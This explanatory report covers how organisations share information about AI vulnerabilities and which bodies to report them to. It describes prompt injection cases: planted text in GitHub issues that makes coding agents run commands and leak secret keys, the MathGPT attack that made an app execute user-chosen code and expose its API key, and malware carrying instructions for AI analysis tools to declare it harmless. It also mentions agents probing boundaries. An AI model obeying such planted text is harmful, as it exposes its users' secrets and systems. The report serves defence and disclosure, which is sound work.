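# Sharing AI vulnerabilities and attack patterns between organisations, and coordinating who has access

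## What is shared when AI systems are attacked, and why organisations share it

Threat information sharing means organisations telling one another about security weaknesses and attacks, so that what the first victim learns can protect the rest. Companies in finance, energy and healthcare already do this through membership bodies. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds another reason to share, because many products run on a small number of models, and an attack on one product sometimes works on a rival's with small changes.

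The organisations involved are providers, adopters or both. A provider develops an AI model or system or supplies it to others. An adopter uses a provider's model or system in its own work or products. For example, a firm that builds a coding assistant on another company's model is an adopter of the model and a provider of the assistant.

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, or in the software, data or settings around it, that an attacker can use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems with AI, uses the wider term "flaw" for any condition that lets a system breach a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone means harm. It keeps "incident" for an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

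### Three kinds of information

"AI threat information" can mean three things, and they need different handling.

| What the information concerns | Example | Who can act on it | Steps that usually follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an AI system | Hidden text in a web page makes an AI assistant send out private files | The provider, and every adopter of the product | A report to the provider, disclosure coordinated among several providers, an incident report if harm followed |
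| An attack carried out with AI | A criminal uses a model to write break-in tools | The provider, which can close the account, and the likely victims | Cutting off access, warnings to other providers and to targets, incident reports, limits on who may use strong models |
| A flaw that AI found in ordinary software | A model reads a browser's code and finds a memory error | The maker of the software | Central checking and ranking, a public identifier, a patch, limits on who may use strong models |

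Organisations have an established routine for handling flaws in ordinary software. A researcher tells the maker, the maker writes a patch, and the flaw receives an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known software flaws. When an AI model finds the flaws, the main change is that there are more reports, so the hard part is sorting them.

An attack carried out with AI may involve no flaw in any AI system. In that case the model did what its user asked, and the useful facts to share are the attacker's accounts, methods and targets. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between incidents in which AI is the target, the tool or a part of the affected infrastructure. The response depends on the role AI played. A provider may revoke access or return to an earlier version of a model, an adopter may switch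 off an application, and the victim of an AI-assisted attack needs help with detection and perhaps with the police.

Flaws in AI systems have the least settled reporting route. Longpre and colleagues say that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software vulnerability reporting. Real cases can also fit more than one row of the table. For example, a weakness in an AI coding tool may be in the ordinary code around the model and receive a CVE identifier like any other bug.

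### Indicators and attack patterns

An indicator is a concrete trace of an attack, such as an internet address, a file fingerprint or an account name. An attack pattern describes how an attack proceeds in terms general enough for others to recognise it when the details change, so it stays useful much longer than an indicator.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user or operator. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published a prompt injection method against AI agents (systems that act by running commands and using other software) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the method worked on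 products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and all three companies confirmed the findings. An outsider writes a title or comment on a code project. The agent reads it, runs the commands it calls for, and posts secret keys to GitHub, where the attacker can collect them.

If a victim shares only the exact wording of the attack and the account that posted it, other organisations can block both, but the attacker can rephrase the text and open a new account in minutes. Anthropic responded by disallowing one of the tools its agent could use. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method still worked in principle after that change and that only the text would need updating, though he had not attempted a full bypass.

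The pattern is an agent that reads text from strangers while it holds secrets and can run commands. An adopter can check its own systems for this pattern without seeing the attack text, including systems that have nothing to do with GitHub. Guan expects the same weakness in email agents, chat bots and deployment tools. Indicators still have some value in the first hours of an attack, when organisations can use them to find out who else the same attacker has reached.

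By August 2026, a related weakness had turned up in a product from a fourth company, OpenAI. Elad Meged of Novee Security showed at the Black Hat conference that coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shared the same flaw. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* describes it as a failed handoff of trust: one stage of the product marks something as safe, and a later stage gives that mark more authority than the first decision justified. Meged tested each agent in its maker's own code project with the default settings, so the providers could not blame careless users. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* points out that the three agents had similar defaults, so adopters who ran them in automated workflows could inherit the same exposure.

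### How far a flaw carries from one model to another

These cases come from researchers who were looking for a shared weakness. A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI providers and UK and US government AI institutes gives better evidence of how often attacks transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success depended only on the harmful action in seven others, and only on the final answer in the remaining two. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

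The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, often worked on other weak models, but they worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

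These figures need some care because the Opus sample contains only 44 attacks. Participants could also carry a trick from one model to the next during the contest, which may inflate the apparent transfer, and they could see more of the agent's situation than a real attacker normally would. Providers have since replaced many of the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, reports less transfer. It describes most attacks as tailored to one model and one task, though a significant minority worked across several after minimal changes. Most individual attack texts are probably worth sending only to the provider concerned. The exceptions are those that beat a well-defended model or also work on other models.

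The asymmetry also suggests that providers don't benefit equally from sharing. On these numbers, the provider with the most robust model can contribute the most useful attack data but has the least to learn from its rivals' data. It can still learn from them about weaknesses outside the model, as the coding-agent cases show.

### Why AI flaws are harder to pass on than software flaws

Repeating the steps that trigger a software bug usually reproduces it, but an AI model can give different outputs to the same input. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had first succeeded against. A recipient who tries a reported attack once and fails has learned little about whether it works. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in ten, ten tries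 will all fail about 35% of the time, and a tester needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

The cause can also be hard to locate, because it may lie in the model, the data, or the application that controls what the model may read and do. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise AI security testing for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it. In the GitHub case, the trouble came largely from the combination of tools, secrets and untrusted text. Two organisations using the same model may therefore face quite different risks, and a risk may also be common to organisations whose models differ.

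It can also be unclear when a flaw has been fixed. Google responded to Guan by adding protective wording to its agent's standing instructions, but the agent kept the same tools. GitHub classified the issue as a known architectural limitation. Meged found three vulnerabilities in Anthropic's GitHub product, each after the company had patched the previous one, and eSecurity Planet reports that several patches came before the CVE identifier. An adopter that relaxed its precautions when told the first patch had fixed the product would have done so too early.

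Finally, many products use the same base model. Providers told Longpre and colleagues that a name such as "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. If a warning identifies only the model, an adopter cannot tell whether its own product is affected.

### Reasons to share and reasons to hold back

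Gekker and colleagues argue for sharing on the grounds that state-backed attackers coordinate their campaigns and share tools, while defenders often work alone. A failure that one organisation discovers can therefore stay unknown to others until it happens to them. They add that in AI specifically, a few developers hold most of the security-critical knowledge, and few established channels connect those developers with one another or with adopters. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly, since a vulnerability may stop mattering within months as models change.

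Current practice falls well short of this. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations in mid-2025. Eight of the systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw in many models has to notify each company separately. The researchers may have missed private exchanges, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps some leading developers coordinate. But such exchanges don't benefit an outside adopter that never hears of them.

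Organisations have understandable reasons for not reporting flaws. An organisation that reports one bears the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to others, including rivals that contribute nothing. Lawyers worry about liability, contracts that forbid disclosure, and competition law when rivals meet to exchange information. Gekker and colleagues treat these as problems to solve with rules on membership, information handling and legal protection. This seems right, because a general appeal to cooperate doesn't protect an organisation from a lawsuit.

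The fear of helping attackers deserves more weight than the fear of embarrassment. A collection of unpatched flaws is itself a target, as Longpre and colleagues concede about their proposal to send one report to many recipients. Attackers, like defenders, can also learn from an attack pattern that no provider can fully fix. The competition organisers dealt with this risk by giving recipients different levels of access. Each participating provider received the attacks on its own models and on openly downloadable ones, the British and American institutes received everything, and the public received 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. The arrangement has not deterred providers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners.

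### How experts ranked information sharing in 2026

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, published a ranking of what the AI security field should do next. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

The ranking rests on a small panel. The researchers invited 30 experts to scoping interviews and held five, from which they drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. A workshop of 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) extended the list and scored projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven further experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on each by searching public sources. The final tally covered 68 projects. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

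average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Before averaging, the researchers converted the five importance scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which makes the top of the table sensitive to single votes. If one of the 14 participants changed a project's score from 4 to 5, its average would rise by more than six points, and only 0.14 points separated first and second place. Second place therefore shows little more than that a project ranked near the top. Participants were recruited through professional networks, and the researchers warn of sampling bias. They also disclose that Irregular sells services that several of their recommendations would favour, though they do not list information sharing among those recommendations.

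The headline entry also merges three separate projects with rather different scores.

| Project before the merger | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares threat intelligence with AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| New organisational infrastructure for sharing, such as a dedicated membership body for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

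Government intelligence for AI developers ranked second for importance. Exchange among the organisations themselves, through something like an AI version of the membership bodies in other sectors, ranked seventh. The cost-effectiveness rank comes from the reporting protocols, which scored about seven times as high on that measure as a new body did. A low score can reflect heavy effort or many existing projects, so it does not prove that a new body would be poor value, but it suggests that agreeing on how to report is a more cost-effective place to start.

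## Which body to send a report to

An organisation that finds a flaw in an AI product normally reports it to the provider first, because only the provider can change the product. But that report doesn't warn other adopters, and it may bring little help to an organisation under attack. To warn others or get help, the sender needs another body. The candidates in the US, the UK and the EU differ a great deal in whom they admit and how well they currently work.

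The choice also depends on what the sender wants to happen next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities. Information sharing is continuous and usually two-way, and it covers warnings about possible attacks and lessons from past ones. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority once an event crosses a set threshold, generally because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum warns that a body able to receive reports may lack the capacity to act on them. A voluntary report to a sharing body doesn't satisfy a legal duty to notify a regulator.

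### JCDC and the NSA's AI Security Center

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is the US government's main programme for working with companies against hackers. It is part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security. Since 2021 its partners, which include companies, other agencies and foreign governments, have planned for future threats, analysed attacks in progress and published defensive guidance.

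In January 2025 CISA published JCDC's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide for providers and adopters of AI systems on sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities. It grew out of two exercises that Microsoft and the AI data company Scale AI hosted in 2024. CISA reported about 150 participants from government, industry and international partners, and 21 industry partners contributed to the playbook. Sharing is voluntary. Partners use a checklist to tell CISA what happened. The playbook describes what CISA may do next, but partners are not guaranteed a particular response. Organisations outside JCDC can report incidents through CISA's public reporting service.

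JCDC lost most of its support staff six months after the playbook appeared. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew a contract with the technology firm ICF in time, and a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10. The programme has few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and maintain relations with other agencies. A report needs this work to reach anyone beyond the person who opens it. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but would not say what they were.

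CISA may have rebuilt some of this capacity since then. It was trying to fill its depleted ranks in February 2026, but later accounts are not encouraging. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to join policy discussions about the changing threat. Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (November 2026) that public discussions of the administration's new AI task force had left CISA out. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

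CISA still handles AI-related reports. It is one of the agencies behind Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the White House launched in July 2026 for software flaws found by AI. A JCDC partner with a named contact therefore has good reason to keep using that contact. Anyone else should probably send CISA a copy, but not delay other warnings while waiting for an answer.

In July 2026, the department also created a set of advisory councils called ANCHOR-CI. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes four types of council with an initial term of two years. They bring government and infrastructure operators together to discuss threats and recommend policy. A provider might use them to get to know the right officials, but they are a poor place to report an urgent flaw.

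The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and helps protect military and classified networks, has run an AI Security Center since 2023. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works mainly with defence contractors and the technology companies that serve them. Most of what the AI Security Center publishes is guidance on securing AI, often written with CISA and allied agencies, so outsiders have little evidence of how it handles individual reports. A defence contractor or large provider may be able to get intelligence about foreign attackers through the center, but an adopter with no defence work has little reason to start there.

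### Sector ISACs

ISACs (Information Sharing and Analysis Centers) are membership bodies for sectors such as finance, healthcare, energy, water and information technology. Members send in indicators, attack patterns and questions. They receive alerts and analysis, and can ask peers whether they have seen the same thing.

For a bank or hospital that wants to warn its peers about an attack, the sector ISAC is probably the most dependable choice. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* reports that AI threats are a frequent topic in the technical committee and special interest groups of the information technology sector's ISAC, and that ISACs share intelligence with one another through a national council. This is IT-ISAC's account of its own work and includes no figures, but adopters can already join the meetings and mailing lists.

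A sector's ISAC is less useful for getting an AI product fixed. A financial ISAC can warn its member banks that a coding assistant leaks secret keys, but it can't change the assistant. Hospitals that use the same product will hear of the problem only if someone passes the warning to their sector.

Some ISACs are also short of money or people. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments in the US, many of which have fewer than five dedicated security employees. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that these governments have had to take on more of their own defence after changes in federal support for the ISAC. In the September 2026 pilot, participants use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to address first. This may help understaffed governments defend themselves, but it doesn't give them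 a new way to report flaws in OpenAI's own products.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the most serious risks from advanced models. As of May 2026 the participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards or repairing their own systems. For example, a member that receives a jailbreak from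 a rival can run it against its own model and train the model to resist it, but may not use it to improve an unrelated product.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the exchange had helped them improve their models. In testimony in June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, described the private channel as operating (Meserole (2026)). The channel therefore seems to work, but outsiders can't tell how well, because the Forum has not published how many reports members send, how quickly members act on them or which flaws they fixed as a result.

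It also leaves out most of the organisations that need warnings. xAI and the Chinese developers are not among the six, and adopters can't take part unless they are members. In February the Forum planned a pilot with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on the expansion. An adopter that finds a jailbreak can report it to the provider and, if the provider is a member, ask whether it will pass the finding on. The adopter has no right to learn what the other members found when they tried the jailbreak.

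Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum made sure that researchers at other member firms knew about several jailbreak methods published by Anthropic and reports on misuse published by OpenAI, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This lighter arrangement could also suit outsiders such as ISACs, and extending it to them would take little effort because the material is already public.

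### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) could eventually admit a much wider group. Members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 technology organisations, proposed it on 4 August 2026 with the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the draft plan. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, SAFE would notify those affected, and participants would analyse the causes together. They would examine the model, its safeguards and tools, the software it runs in, the monitoring and the people operating it. In return, participants might receive reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings.

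Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that existing disclosure routes don't suit AI agents, because there may be no patch to issue or identifier to publish when an agent finds and uses access it should not have had. He overstates this somewhat, since providers patched several of the coding-agent flaws and at least one received a CVE identifier. He makes a stronger case for near misses, which he expects to be the most valuable reports because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. An ISAC member could mention a near miss to its peers, but few organisations would think to report an attack that their own software attempted but did not complete.

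SAFE was still a proposal when its backers announced it, and they openly asked others to help write the rules. Under the draft, governance would be independent and no single vendor would control the findings. A security team should confirm that SAFE has a working intake process and settled confidentiality terms before sending it anything sensitive.

### The UK and the EU

In the UK, organisations can report cyber incidents to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC gives direct help in the most serious cases and uses reports to warn other organisations. It also takes reports of flaws in the government's online services. Someone who finds a flaw in a commercial AI product should report it to the provider first.

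In the EU, the usual contact is a national CSIRT (computer security incident response team). EU law requires each member state to designate one as a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator can contact a provider on the finder's behalf, help the two agree on a disclosure timetable, and work with its counterparts when a flaw affects several countries. A prompt injection flaw that exposes private files fits this procedure reasonably well, but a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text probably fits less well because the procedure developed around flaws in software and digital services.

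ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the network of national CSIRTs and maintains a European vulnerability database. For an organisation that wants to make a voluntary report or needs help, the national team is still the right contact. Even if their staff see fewer AI cases, the NCSC and the CSIRTs are safer choices than any of the new AI-specific schemes because they are permanent public bodies with established routines.

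### What happened to the AI-ISAC

The US government planned to fill this gap with an ISAC for AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to create one together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators.

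Six months later the plan was at the draft memo stage. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that officials were considering "a couple of different options" and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that he wanted to avoid creating a body too similar to what companies might already have, and that he worried a poorly designed centre would lead the industry to set up its own parallel group.

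There is no public sign that the centre has opened since. In July 2026, the newest item on CyberScoop's AI-ISAC page was still its report of Andersen's February remarks. Until the department announces how to join, organisations should treat the government's AI-ISAC as a plan. Meanwhile, the industry has proposed SAFE, which looks rather like the parallel group Andersen hoped to avoid, although its backers did not present it as a response to the delay.

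The name AI-ISAC can mislead because a private body already uses it. The International Association of Certified ISAOs, which supports information-sharing organisations, hosts this body at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. According to its launch announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (EIN Presswire, 2025), it will provide a secure platform for sharing intelligence and round-the-clock monitoring. Two former Department of Homeland Security officials spoke at its opening webinar in October 2025. But the announcement lists no member companies and mentions no mandate under the Action Plan, and EIN Presswire disclaims responsibility for its accuracy. Anyone considering membership should ask which AI providers belong, who can see submissions and what members have received so far.

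### Whether AI needs a new body

IT-ISAC thinks the government doesn't need to create an AI-ISAC. It sees AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has proposed separate ISACs for phishing or custom-built malware. An ISAC is useful because its analysts look at all the threats to a sector and tell members which matter most. Federal agencies can already share any intelligence they have about attacks that use AI through procedures that ISACs trust. A new organisation would spend time and money repeating this work.

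This argument is persuasive for attacks carried out with AI. A hospital that receives a convincing fake message needs to know how to recognise and stop it, and it may hardly matter that a model wrote the text. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new body could draw members and government attention away from it, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. However, the argument has little bearing on flaws in AI systems themselves. Unlike malware, an AI model has a provider that can change it for every user at once. A flaw in a widely used model also affects banks, hospitals and utilities together, so each sector's ISAC would see only part of the problem.

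AI providers can also see attacks that ISAC members can't. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, cites an attack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring. Anthropic could see what the attacker asked its model to do, while each victim could see at most the activity on its own network. CNAS takes this as evidence that AI companies and government need to exchange information, and notes that the administration's approach relies heavily on such voluntary cooperation.

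Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants something closer to an intelligence centre. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) starts from a dispute in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared facts and no routine for dealing with each other, so they improvised the rules.

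Her proposed AI threat fusion centre would build that relationship before the next crisis. She is particularly concerned about biological weapons. Companies and agencies have some practice exchanging information about cyberattacks, which are common. But biological misuse is rare, the relevant intelligence is often highly classified, and government and AI companies have no established way to discuss it. A centre for cyber threats alone would therefore leave out some of the cases that worry her most. She cites similar proposals, including a call by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for a federal "fusion point" for information on AI risk.

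The June dispute also shows a risk, because a company that has just had its models taken down after a jailbreak may hesitate to tell a government centre about the next one. Hersman herself says that trust between the government and AI companies is low. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants expect regulators to use what they share against them. A fusion centre would need clear limits on how officials may use company reports, and even then it would mainly serve a few large developers with cleared staff.

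A third proposal would give AI companies a place in the existing system. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The designation would bring free services and tailored threat intelligence. Former officials quoted in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* thought that leading AI companies would eventually receive some form of this status, but saw obstacles. Matt Hayden, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, predicted that agencies would fight over which one should lead. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management centre, said the 16 existing sectors already vary widely in how they function.

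IT-ISAC seems right that attacks using AI belong with the existing ISACs, and Hersman makes a reasonable case for a small classified channel. The largest remaining gap is between the Frontier Model Forum, whose members know most about flaws in AI models, and the adopters that run those models. A new AI-ISAC could close this gap, as could an agreement for the Forum to send suitable warnings to the sector ISACs. The agreement could probably be arranged quickly.

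### Matching the finding to the channel

A report should usually go first to whoever can stop the harm soonest, and then to whoever can warn others or press for action. During an active attack, the sender should contact both at once. The national incident body is CISA in the US, the NCSC in the UK and the national CSIRT in an EU country.

| Finding | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
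| A flaw in one AI product | The provider | The sector ISAC, once the provider has had a chance to fix it; a disclosure coordinator if the provider doesn't answer |
| A flaw that seems to affect several providers | Each provider | CERT/CC, a disclosure coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, or the coordinating CSIRT in the EU |
| A jailbreak that a Frontier Model Forum member thinks may work on rivals' models | The Forum's private channel | Direct contact with affected providers outside the Forum |
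| An attack in progress through an adopter's AI system | The provider, which may be able to cut off access | The national incident body |
| An attack carried out with AI against an organisation | The national incident body | The sector ISAC |
| A provider's discovery that a customer is using its model to attack others | The likely victims and the national incident body | The Frontier Model Forum, if the provider is a member |
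| A flaw that AI found in ordinary software | The maker of the software | Gold Eagle in the US, or the coordinating CSIRT in the EU |
| A near miss by an AI agent | The provider | The sector ISAC, or SAFE once it accepts reports |
| A dangerous new capability in a provider's model | A government contact the provider already has | The Frontier Model Forum, if the provider is a member |

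## What a useful report contains

A useful report lets the recipient work out whether it has the same problem and what to do about it, without contacting the sender. The JCDC playbook has a checklist for such reports.

### The voluntary sharing checklist

The sender starts by briefly describing the incident or vulnerability and stating how confident they are in that description. The recipient needs this information to decide how quickly to act. For example, a bank might switch off a coding assistant if the sender has confirmed that keys were stolen, but only check its logs if the sender suspects a theft. A separate confidence level for each claim helps, because a sender may be certain that files left its network but unsure whether a prompt injection was the cause.

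A useful report also includes how and when the sender detected the problem. The recipient can use the dates to decide how far back to search its logs, and the detection method to judge whether it could have missed the same attack. For example, if the sender noticed the attack through an unusual bill, a recipient that doesn't monitor its spending could have missed a similar one.

A report should include the affected model's name and version, and how the user accessed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the location, because it can determine which laws apply. Most of the reporting systems in the survey collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. The sender should also give the time of the attack, because a provider can change a hosted model without renaming it.

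Connected systems are the data, tools and accounts that the AI system could reach. An adopter can use this entry to judge how much damage the same attack would do in its own setup. For example, a prompt injection that is only a nuisance in a chatbot with no tools may expose every message in the mailbox when an assistant has access to email.

The entry on victims lets CISA or an ISAC warn others like them, such as customers of the same supplier. The entry on wider impact covers harm that could spread to other organisations or sectors, which helps a coordinator decide which report to handle first. The sender should label any guesses in either entry.

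Under mitigation, the sender lists the measures that worked and, to save the recipient time, those that failed. The sender should also say whether anyone repeated the attack after the fix, since several patches to the coding agents described earlier could still be bypassed.

Information about the attacker includes account names, methods and apparent aims. A provider can use an account name to find the same person's other activity and close the account. A guess about which country or group was responsible is much less useful to most recipients, and a mistaken guess can lead them to look for the wrong thing.

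The technical evidence consists of logs, indicators, samples and the steps to reproduce the attack. Some indicators are specific to AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a security company's list of malicious model files found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with a fingerprint for each file. An organisation can check the fingerprints of models it has downloaded against this list. An ordinary fingerprint no longer matches if the attacker changes a single byte of the file, so the researchers suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints. They review the methods but don't test them on a collection of malicious models.

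For attacks on language models, the sender should also say how many times it tried the attack and how often the attack worked, because a percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. An attack that worked in 3 of 30 tries and one that worked in 30 of 300 both have a measured success rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 27% in the first case and about 7% to 14% in the second.

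Few senders will have all of this on the first day. The forms Longpre and colleagues compared ranged from 7 fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (MITRE's), with 28 to 45 on CISA's incident form. Recipients wanted detail, while the people who file reports wanted short forms. FLARE-AI, the researchers' own reporting system, addresses this conflict by showing some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

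Optional fields tend to stay empty. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,300 incidents, had the basic facts, but most lacked the optional classifications. Someone short of time should probably send the description, the affected product and version, the connected systems and any working mitigation first, and the rest later.

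### The MathGPT case, field by field

The playbook illustrates the checklist with MathGPT, a public web application that answered maths questions. Language models were poor at exact arithmetic at the time, so the application had OpenAI's GPT-3 turn each question into computer code, then ran the code and showed the user the result. In January 2023 a researcher found that a user could type a request that overrode the application's instructions and made the model write different code, which the application also ran. One such request gave the researcher the secret key that the application used to pay for GPT-3, and another made the application stop responding.

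The entries below follow the public account of the case in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, with "unknown" wherever that account is silent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | A user's text could make the application run code of the user's choosing, which exposed a secret key and could take the service down |
| Confidence | High, because the researcher carried out the attack on the live application |
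| Detection | An outside researcher's tests; whether the operator's own monitoring noticed them is unknown |
| Affected model and version | GPT-3; exact version unknown |
| Connected systems | The computer hosting the application, the settings stored on it, and the paid GPT-3 account |
| Victims | The application's operator; number of users affected by the outage unknown |
| Wider impact | Any application that runs model-written code close to secrets; earlier misuse by someone else unknown |
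| Mitigation | The teams responsible filtered some prompts and replaced the key |
| Attacker | A researcher who reported the flaw; no malicious attacker known |
| Technical data | The researcher's requests and the resulting code; success rate over repeated tries unknown |

Writing "unknown" is more useful than leaving a blank, because the recipient then knows that nobody has established the answer. "None" should mean that somebody looked and found nothing. The most important unknown here is whether there was earlier misuse. Anyone who found the flaw before the researcher could have copied the key, so the operator had to treat it as stolen and was right to replace it even without evidence of theft.

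The missing model version matters less than usual because, even if a newer model resisted the particular requests, the application would still run whatever code the model wrote. A recipient that had stopped using GPT-3 might dismiss the report if it read only the entry on the model.

### Turning the case into a pattern

Few companies run a maths application, so a report about MathGPT needs a version that a different company can use. It might read:

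> An application passes a user's text to a language model and runs the code the model writes. The code can read secrets, and there is no effective limit on what it does or how long it runs. A user can phrase a request so that the code reveals the secrets or stops the service.

A company that sells a data analysis assistant could act on this. Its engineers would search their software for every place where a model's output goes to a code interpreter, a command line or a database. For each one, they would check which secrets and files the running code can reach, and whether the system stops it after a set time. Then they would search the logs for code that read stored settings, jobs that ran unusually long, and use of the company's keys from unfamiliar addresses.

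The company can also see from the pattern that running the code in an isolated environment is a better fix than filtering prompts, which an attacker can get round with new wording. If that environment holds no secrets and limits time and memory, a user may still make the model write strange code, but the code can do much less harm.

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, offers a more formal way to write such patterns. He divides an attack into seven components:

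- the carrier, which is the innocent-looking content around the instruction
- the delivery route
- concealment
- the part that breaks out of the original task
- the part that gains extra power, either by overcoming the model's refusals or by misusing permissions it already has
- the payload, which is what the attacker wants done
- the return channel that brings the result back

Some components may be absent. In the MathGPT attack, the attacker was the user, so delivery was direct. The request broke out of the maths task and misused the application's existing ability to run code. The payload was meant to steal a secret and stop the service, and the stolen key appeared on the screen.

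McHugh's main recommendation is to label the attacker's intent, because many different wordings can make a model take the same action. With intent labels, two attacks with no words in common may count as the same technique. One of his examples is a malware sample from June 2025 that contained instructions for AI analysis tools to declare it harmless. Check Point, the security company that found it, reported that the instructions failed against the models it tested. The exact wording was therefore of little use, but the technique of putting instructions for AI analysis tools inside malware was new to many defenders.

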